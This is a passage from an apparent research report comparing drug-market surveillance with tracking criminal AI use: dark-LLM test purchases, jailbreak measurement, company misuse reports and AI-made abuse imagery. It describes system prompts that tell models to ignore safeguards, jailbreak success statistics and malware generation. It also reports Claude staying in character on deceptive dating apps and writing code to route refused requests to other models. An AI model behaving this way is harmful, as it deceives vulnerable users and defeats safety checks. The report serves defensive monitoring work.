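The researchers called a product mislabelled only if it contained none of the advertised drug. By that definition, a third of the Polish purchases and none of the British ones were mislabelled. The Polish team had only 19 samples, so its rate would have changed a lot if two or three of them had tested differently. The British team had 84 samples, but from just five shops. The paper gives no overall rate, and an average would mean little when one country supplied nearly half the samples.

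Most of the mislabelled products contained a close relative of the advertised drug, such as 4-MEC in place of 3-MMC, so a shop's label was better evidence of a drug's chemical family than of the exact drug. Knowing the family may not protect the person taking it. One packet sold as the stimulant 4-FA contained α-PVP, which is much more potent. Most shops advertised purity above 90%, but the Polish samples averaged less than 60%.

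Forum monitoring helped the British team decide what to buy. It had planned to order 5-APB and 6-APB, but a ban largely removed them from British shops. Forum users were already discussing 5-EAPB as a replacement, so the team ordered that, and all eight samples contained it. Police seizures often did not yet include such replacements. This is a rare case in which researchers followed a drug from forum posts to a shop listing to a laboratory result.

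The Slovenian Police (2016) also made test purchases, but some websites never delivered. Parcels from China were marked only with numbers, and their papers listed the contents as acrylic paint or vanillin. Parcels from Canada came with a chemical name and structure. The contents often differed from what the seller had declared.

### What drug checking adds

A test purchase shows what one shop sent on one day, while drug-checking services test drugs that people have already bought and may be about to take. The Dutch health ministry decided in 1992 to fund the first such service in Europe, the Drug Information and Monitoring System. Users hand in a sample and learn what is in it. If the result is dangerous, the service warns them and sometimes the public. *Drug testing in Europe* (2016) pools nearly 46,000 results from six countries between 2008 and 2013, far more samples than researchers could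 buy themselves.

These services are especially useful for checking online sales of new drugs. *Purity, adulteration and price of drugs bought on-line versus off-line* covers 32,663 Dutch samples, of which users had bought only 928 online. The online share never exceeded 6% for established drugs such as ecstasy and cocaine, but it was more than a third for new psychoactive substances. The samples are not random, since people may be more likely to hand in a drug that worries them.

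Drug checking can also correct forum reports that name the wrong drug. *Self-reported Subjective Effects of Analytically Confirmed New Psychoactive Substances Consumed by e-Psychonauts* sets out a study to deal with this problem by recruiting people who try new drugs before they become popular, collecting their accounts of the effects and letting them send samples to a laboratory.

### Trying criminal chatbots

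In their 2023 study of dark LLMs, Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services they found. They always asked for a free copy first, and two sellers provided one. Another seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them. The team paid for ten other services, three of which never arrived. By comparison, 18 of the roughly 160 drug orders that the I-TREND teams placed never arrived.

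The researchers took 31 harmful requests from the sellers' own advertisements, which should have favoured the sellers, and gave each request to each service three times. They checked whether the resulting programs, emails and web pages worked and got past security scanners. The best service produced programs that compiled and went undetected for 67% of the requests for malicious code, but the worst did so for only 5%, and price did not predict quality.

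A program that runs and goes undetected may still do no harm. Two security professionals spent four days examining 30 such programs and found that four were harmless. The team also tested 50 programs that the services had written to attack two known weaknesses in a piece of call-centre software. Only 22 compiled, and none of those worked. Most just printed a description of the weakness or fetched a web page about it. Some programs did succeed against a training system that was deliberately built to be insecure.

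The AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, were also unimpressive. Participants in an online survey recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before chatbots were common. The survey left out sender addresses, which people often use to spot a fake.

These results are more than three years old, and models have improved greatly since. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* summarises newer tests by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, of two products, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. Unit 42 found that security software could still detect much of the malware these products generated, whereas scanners in Lin and colleagues' tests flagged almost none of the working code. The two teams may have used different kinds of detection, since a scanner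 that looks for known files can miss a new program that another tool would catch when it runs. A report that a tool's output is "undetectable" is therefore of little use unless it names the scanner and the date of the test.

### Which model is inside?

The AI equivalent of a mislabelled packet is a product that runs on a different model from the one the seller names. Lin and colleagues could sometimes find the model's name in the product's source code or on its hosting page. For three services, they had to infer it from the answers the service gave. They collected about 15,000 answers from six candidate models and trained software to identify which model had produced each one, with 87% precision and recall. The results for the three services matched the sellers' statements and the other clues.

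This method needs reference material, as laboratory tests of drugs do. If a seller had used a seventh model, the software would still have picked one of the six.

A familiar brand name also doesn't show which model a tool runs on. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* covers a 2025 investigation by the security company Cato Networks into two newer versions of WormGPT. One ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In both cases, the seller had added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the customer's messages) that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

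Who can stop a product depends on which model it uses. Grok runs as a service that xAI controls, so the company could look for the seller's instructions and cancel the account. Mistral cannot do the same for a copy of Mixtral on somebody else's computer.

Sellers occasionally reveal which model they use. The apparent developers who told a forum in 2024 that their much-publicised product was nothing special also said, according to Hughes and colleagues, that it used GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model. Their claim is more believable than an advertisement because it undermines the product. But they were also complaining about press coverage, so they had a reason to make the product seem harmless.

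Mislabelling is also common among resellers of ordinary commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested 24 offers of access to named models from three popular resellers. It sent each one specially designed questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers.

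A match with another model suggests a swap but does not prove it. An offer that passes may fail the following week, because the reseller can change the model at any time. Independent websites that test for such swaps have begun to appear and are the closest AI counterpart to drug checking.

### How to test a claimed jailbreak

A jailbreak claim is about what a model will do, so the tester usually knows which model to try. The basic test is to give the model a set of harmful requests, first without the jailbreak and then with it. The first round is necessary because some models answer such requests even without a jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 often did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

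Each request needs several attempts because the answers vary. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average share of attempts that succeed from the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5% and 100 attempts, that is 99.4%, so two testers could accurately report success rates of 5% and 99% for the same jailbreak.

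A request can even succeed without a jailbreak if it is repeated enough times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent unchanged requests to a model 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once by a simple keyword count, and half did by a stricter measure. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of attempts with and without the jailbreak.

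Judging the answers is the hardest step. Keyword matching looks for phrases typical of a refusal and counts everything else as a success, including nonsense. When Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that use less common languages, the average success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a stricter measure. The stricter measure followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model checks whether the answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is.

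Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, which often disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six popular ones and notes that they use different definitions of success. *JailMeter* (2026) tests eight evaluation methods on the same answers. One method identified 85% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 53% of the answers it flagged were real successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although its experiments used only small models. A monitor comparing jailbreaks from month to month should keep the same judge and have people check a sample of its decisions.

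Suppose a forum user claims to have a new jailbreak. A tester makes 20 harmful requests, five times each without the jailbreak and then five times each with it, and experts mark which answers would be useful.

| Result | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are not refusals (of 100) | 10 | 70 |
| Useful answers (of 100) | 5 | 28 |
| Requests with at least one useful answer (of 20) | 3 | 12 |

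The tester could report a success rate of 70%, 28% or 60%, depending on the row. The rise in useful answers from 5% to 28% is the best single measure of what the jailbreak adds. The 60% figure is better for judging the risk from somebody willing to try five times, but it is based on only 20 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

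In the example, 28 of the 70 answers that got past the safeguards were useful. The other 42 may have been poor because the jailbreak degraded the model's performance, or because the model lacked the relevant knowledge to begin with. Experts would struggle to identify the cause from the harmful answers alone.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, get around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They train or instruct a model to refuse questions about mathematics, for example, then jailbreak it and compare its accuracy with that of the original model. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbroken model loses, counting only questions it does not refuse:

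jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Suppose the original model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the jailbroken one answers 90 and gets 54 right. The jailbroken model's accuracy is 54 out of 90, or 60%, so the tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. Dividing the 54 correct answers by all 100 questions would give a loss of 32.5%, but that would count refusals as wrong answers.

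The StrongREJECT paper had already found that jailbreaks lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect for eight kinds of jailbreak, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others barely reduced it. The biggest losses came from methods that substantially rewrote the request.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's models. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6, when given the most time to think, lost only 7.7%. One reason is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which stronger models are better at reading. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under the strongest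 attack in the study, which got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time.

The loss was larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required taking actions, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, so they don't measure how well a jailbroken model would guide someone through a real project. For each jailbreak, the team also reported the result from the best of ten ways of asking, which an ordinary user might not find.

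Zhu and colleagues advise AI companies not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model much less capable. Monitors should be just as careful, because poor answers from a jailbroken small test model are weak evidence that the same jailbreak would be harmless on a leading model.

### How long a test result stays valid

Someone testing a jailbreak needs no chemical reference standard and can start immediately. The I-TREND teams had to wait for parcels, and some of the reference standards they ordered were for drugs that then disappeared from the shops.

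A laboratory result for a drug sample stays valid longer than a jailbreak test result, although the next packet from the same shop may contain something else. A jailbreak result holds only for one version of a model, on one date and with particular settings, such as the degree of randomness and any system prompt. Monitors therefore have to keep repeating jailbreak tests and record these details each time.

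Downloaded models are an exception. Anyone can calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the contents of a file, and matching checksums show that two copies are the same. If the settings are also the same, a test result for one copy applies to every other, whereas a chemist cannot assume that a result for one packet of powder applies to another.

Chemical analysis identifies a substance but does not show what it does to people, so a drug monitor also needs users' reports and hospital data. Testing a dark LLM does show what the product does, but it may not reveal which model the product uses, and an AI monitor may need a second test to find out.

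### Limits on buying, testing and publishing

The I-TREND teams preferred to buy drugs that were still legal, to avoid trouble with the law, so their results are a poor guide to the quality of banned drugs online. The Dutch team avoided the legal risk of buying by relying on samples from users.

Buying a dark LLM gives money to a criminal. Lin and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, followed legal guidance on undercover purchases and did not try to identify sellers. They argue that the benefits to society far outweigh the small added risk. That argument is reasonable for one purchase of each product, but less so for a monitor that would renew every subscription each month. It is weaker still for stolen accounts, because buying one rewards a theft from a particular person or company. Testing free copies and published source code avoids paying criminals, though sellers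 may make the free copy better than the paid product.

Researchers usually also have to conceal who they are. The team that tested the resellers did not contact them during the study because a warning could have changed how the services behaved. For example, a reseller who knew about the test could have supplied the right model until it ended. But this meant sellers had no chance to consent or explain a bad result.

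A successful test may itself produce working malware or dangerous instructions. Lin and colleagues ran the attack programs only against systems they had set up themselves. Testing with harmless questions, as the jailbreak-tax studies did, is safer, but a model may handle them differently from harmful requests. Testing a commercial model may also break its terms of use. Some companies permit it through bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting weaknesses, but the company then sets the rules for testing its own product. Several of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Anthropic's programme.

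Publication is harder to justify for jailbreaks than for drugs. A drug alert has to name the product, because the warning is for people who might take it. An alert that includes the full text of a jailbreak gives it to anybody who wants to misuse it. But other researchers need the text to check a result, and companies need it to block the jailbreak. Lin and colleagues released 182 jailbreaks from their study and reported their findings to the affected companies. A more cautious monitor could publish the type of jailbreak, the model version and the test results, and send the text only to the company and to researchers who agree to protect it.

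Private reporting works only if the recipient acts. Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT, the two chatbot-sharing platforms in their study, about the harmful chatbots in late 2023. Poe asked for the names, while FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

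## Misuse seen by AI companies, hotlines and incident databases

Testing a tool shows what it can do, but not whether anyone has used it to hurt someone. For drugs, evidence of actual harm comes from poison centres, hospitals and toxicology laboratories. For AI, most of it comes from the companies that run the models, and some comes from hotlines that deal with illegal images and from security firms that victims call after a computer break-in.

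### What a company can see in its logs

All requests to a commercial model, and all its answers, pass through the company's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in detail that no forum could have provided. For example, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as many of the matches, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them and about 2.36 million messages.

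Logs also record failures, which criminals seldom advertise. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one. The test failed, and within hours the group was using Claude to try to work out why. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user used anonymous sources instead.

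Some users describe their own operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that the company exposed on 8 October 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for unnamed superiors. OpenAI could read what the operators claimed to have achieved and investigate whether it was true.

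Like a blood test, an AI company's log can show use that nobody has posted about, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow an influence operation once the material is published. A Turkish company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, and its dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures because they came from the company's own software.

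The logs also have gaps. Someone who uses a stolen access key looks like the key's owner, and one activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will not retain their conversations, and a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is not available used such an agreement to hide its requests. Other misuse is logged but looks innocent. The dating studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the customers were paying under false pretences.

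Evidence from victims' computers can fill some of these gaps, because it does not depend on which model the attacker used. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, draws on break-ins investigated by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, and on the use of Google's Gemini models. In May 2026 Google reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a weakness unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with help from AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

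### Did a forum give earlier notice?

Anthropic's two most detailed collections of cases, from August 2025 and September 2026, let us ask whether a forum monitor could have seen the same operations sooner.

| Operation | Date | Earlier forum post or listing |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware kits from a British seller | On sale from January 2025 | Yes, the seller's own listing |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | Not known |
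| Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European targets | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | Not known |
| Dating apps with Claude as the match | Observed in April 2026 | Not known |
| Pro-Russian propaganda on Central African radio | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | Not known |

Anthropic (2025) described the first case, in which the seller used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it on forums including Dread for $400 to $1,200. The listing appeared about seven months before Anthropic published the case in August, but a forum monitor's lead over the company was probably shorter, since Anthropic may have caught the account well before then. The seller used Claude before there was anything to sell, so the first evidence would have been in the logs. A forum monitor would have seen ransomware for sale, which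 is common on crime forums, and could easily have missed that AI helped make it. The word list that Sundriyal and colleagues used on Dread would have matched the listing only if the seller had mentioned AI.

ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left in them. The same person sold stolen payment cards through Telegram. A monitor who found that shop would have learned about card fraud, but not necessarily about the person's use of Claude or the next victim. The monitor would also have had little time to act. In one break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

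The Russian spies had no customers to attract, so they had less reason to post anywhere. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. They targeted more than 20 organisations, and their AI agents automatically rebuilt their malware whenever security products detected it. Microsoft gave some public warning in July 2026, before Anthropic's September report, when it described how the group used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. That warning came from a security company's research rather than from a forum.

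The dating apps were designed for public app stores, where anyone could have found them, but they hid how they worked from the stores' reviewers. The studio's software tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Some of those customers may have complained in reviews or on consumer websites, which would be better places than a crime forum to look for this kind of fraud.

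In the radio case, Anthropic began its inquiry after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project had already studied the radio station and the people behind it, so Anthropic could look for their account. In the logs, Anthropic found material the project could not have seen from outside, including employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia and a scoring system for deciding which journalists to dismiss.

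A "not known" case may still have had an earlier forum post, because Anthropic was describing what it found and had no particular reason to search old posts. Finding out would require searching a dated forum archive such as CrimeBB for the names, payment addresses and websites from each case. The companies publish some of these details, so the search is feasible for at least part of the material.

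Resellers of stolen or discounted access should be easier to find this way, since they need customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude. The group gave customers a different model and software that stole their Claude login details, then sold those details to other resellers. A listings monitor could have found the offer. A test purchase could have exposed the fraud, but the buyer would have risked having their own login details stolen.

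The two kinds of evidence are also not entirely independent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists open sources among the ways the company discovers misuse, along with detection tools, enforcement staff and intelligence partners, so some of its cases may have begun with a forum post.

### What the companies leave out

A toxicology laboratory can report how many samples it tested and how many were positive, but AI companies rarely publish equivalent figures. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Twenty reported cases could therefore come from 50 investigations or 5,000, and a rise from one report to the next might reflect only a larger team of investigators.

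Anthropic came closer to a proper count when it searched for biological research in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 separate projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. However, Anthropic does not report how many projects its search might have missed.

Anthropic also withheld the biologists' institutions and countries, and some of the organisms and techniques. It reasons that the biologists are working scientists who may have meant no harm, and that naming them could endanger them. This is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the work was as worrying as Anthropic believes. In the dating case, the company published some internet addresses and app names and described how the apps got past the stores' reviewers, but it told only Apple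 and Google which publisher accounts had offered the apps.

The companies have an interest in how they describe misuse. Anthropic devotes a large part of its report to accusing Chinese competitors of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. If the accusations are correct, this was fraud on a huge scale, but Anthropic is both the injured party and the investigator. If those exchanges were counted together with the dating messages and hacking sessions, copying by business rivals would look like almost all AI misuse.

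Anthropic also reports that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it highlights their safeguards. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three of the months the report covers, so there was also less time to misuse it or to detect misuse.

OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest, because it depends on new data centres and was a target of the campaigns it reported. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other had links to a network of fake profiles that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI presents the campaigns as a sign of Chinese intentions towards American AI, but acknowledges that most of the posts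 got little or no response. It placed the second group in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

A company's embarrassing admissions deserve more trust than its other claims. Anthropic acknowledges that in a few of the dating conversations it sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Some of those customers had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic also reports that the operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of being banned, and that Claude then wrote much of the code for sending refused requests to more permissive models.

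Outsiders can check influence operations more easily than private conversations, because the finished material is public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of the findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership that the institute still claims on its website. Nobody outside Anthropic can check in the same way how many people talked to the dating personas.

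### AI-made child abuse imagery: a forum that showed the harm

The best evidence for forum monitoring comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. Over five weeks in May and June 2023, the IWF investigated 29 reports of web pages suspected of containing AI-made abuse images and confirmed seven. It then examined a single dark-web forum and reported in October 2023 that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. Analysts set aside those that were clearly legal, assessed the other 11,108 and found that 2,978 broke UK law.

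About 15% of all the AI images posted were therefore criminal. That yield is far higher than in the searches for dark LLMs, where researchers had to discard hundreds of listings for each relevant one. The forum existed for people interested in child abuse, so the analysts did not have to separate a few criminals from many hobbyists, and members wanted to show one another the images the analysts were looking for.

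Confirmation was also much simpler than it is for a jailbreak. The image is itself the illegal material, so a trained analyst can confirm it by looking, without having to buy a tool, repeat a request or decide whether an answer would help a criminal. The forum was also one of the few places where the evidence could appear, since offenders could make the images with open models on their own computers, where no AI company could see them.

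When the IWF returned to the same forum in 2024, it found more than 3,500 new criminal AI images. AI-made abuse videos came later but increased faster, from 13 confirmed by the IWF in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law. Some of the increase may come from wider searching, and the videos came from more than one forum, but wider searching alone is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise. Video generators also improved greatly in that time.

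The first forum study came early enough to matter to lawmakers. In February 2025, 16 months after the IWF's report, the British government announced that it would make it illegal to possess AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. By the standards of early warning for drugs, though, the forum gave early notice of a growing trend rather than a future threat, because offenders had already victimised children by using their photographs.

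A forum can also reveal misuse of a model that has a central log. In January 2026, analysts at the IWF hotline found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. The company that runs Grok could in principle have checked its own records, but the public learned of the images from the hotline.

This success will be hard to copy for other kinds of misuse. The IWF has a special arrangement with British police and prosecutors that allows its staff to view the material, whereas a university team that downloaded it could be committing a crime. Fraud and hacking also seldom leave such direct evidence on a forum. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to write a phishing email doesn't show that anyone was defrauded.

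### Models that leave no central log

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the only records are on that computer. The closest to a full count of such machines covers only those whose owners have left them open to the internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported the results of a 293-day scan for Ollama, a popular program for running these models. They found about 175,000 hosts in 130 countries. Nearly half could use tools, meaning the model could run code or contact other software as well as write text.

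The researchers could read the system prompts, or standing instructions, of roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. The share may be higher or lower among the other models, so this figure may not hold for all 175,000 hosts. A system prompt also shows only what the owner set the model up to do, not what anyone later asked it.

The total also needs caution. A home computer's internet address can change over 293 days, so a scanner may count one machine several times. The scan also could not find models on computers closed to the internet, which is Ollama's normal setting and the obvious choice for a careful criminal. The total therefore counts exposed machines and is a poor basis for estimating how many people misuse open-weight models. The scan does identify machines where strangers could run a model at the owner's expense, and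 whose owners a hosting company could warn.

AI companies sometimes detect users who also use models run locally or on private networks. Anthropic found a user in China who was building software for suppressing air defences and had connected it to a model on an internal network. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If requests stop appearing in one company's logs, the person making them may have given up or switched to a model that nobody monitors.

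Bans and better safeguards could widen this gap. If a company blocks more criminal requests and some of the people making them switch to downloaded models, its logs will show less misuse even if the total has not changed. A drug agency would have a similar problem if users of one substance stopped going to hospitals. Forums may then become relatively more useful, because people who run open-weight models in private still go there to ask which one works best and to share instructions.

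### Incident databases depend on the news

Several public databases collect cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anybody, and its editors link each incident to published reports, most of them from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are good for looking up a known case and finding similar ones. They are much weaker records of outcomes than toxicology results, because they depend on journalists choosing to cover an incident.

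That requirement favours lawsuits, dramatic failures and deepfakes of famous people over small frauds whose victims are ashamed or never learn that AI was involved. It also adds delay. Young and colleagues found that news of synthetic cannabinoids lagged months behind calls to poison centres, and there is no obvious reason for journalists to hear about AI fraud any faster.

Much of the press coverage also comes from the companies' own announcements, so a database that links to three articles about one company report still has only one source. NPR covered OpenAI's findings on the Russian and Iranian campaigns the day OpenAI published them, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) followed a day later. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the Burke Institute case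 two days after OpenAI did.

An article may appear months after an operation began, and after the company stopped it, so using the article's date would exaggerate a forum's lead time. A database could avoid this by recording separately when the misuse began, when somebody detected it and when it became public.

### Who has to report what

EU countries must report a new drug once a laboratory has identified it, whereas AI companies mostly choose what to share and with whom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. The exchange can help a company recognise an attacker whom another member has just banned, but it leaves out non-member companies and researchers who study underground forums.

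Anthropic says it has shared information less formally in several cases. It told other AI companies how the dating studio had used their models, and it worked with partners to take down the networks the virologists' platform used to reach Claude. It usually adds that it shares information "where appropriate", so each company still decides what others need to know.

Some AI developers must now report incidents, but the threshold is high. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within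 15 days. A new jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone would generally fall below both thresholds, whereas a new drug enters the EU's early-warning system for drugs at that stage.

Child abuse material is the main exception. American law requires online companies to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. NCMEC and the IWF also give companies digital fingerprints of known images, so that they can recognise copies without anybody looking at them again. These fingerprints serve much the same purpose as the analytical data in a drug notification. They are less effective against AI-generated images, because an offender can generate a new image that matches no existing fingerprint.

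Compulsory reports can still be of little use. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of those in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train its models. Amazon did not give details of where the images came from, and NCMEC said it could not act on the reports. Because most of the increase came from one company checking its training data, the totals are poor evidence of how much criminals' use of AI grew.
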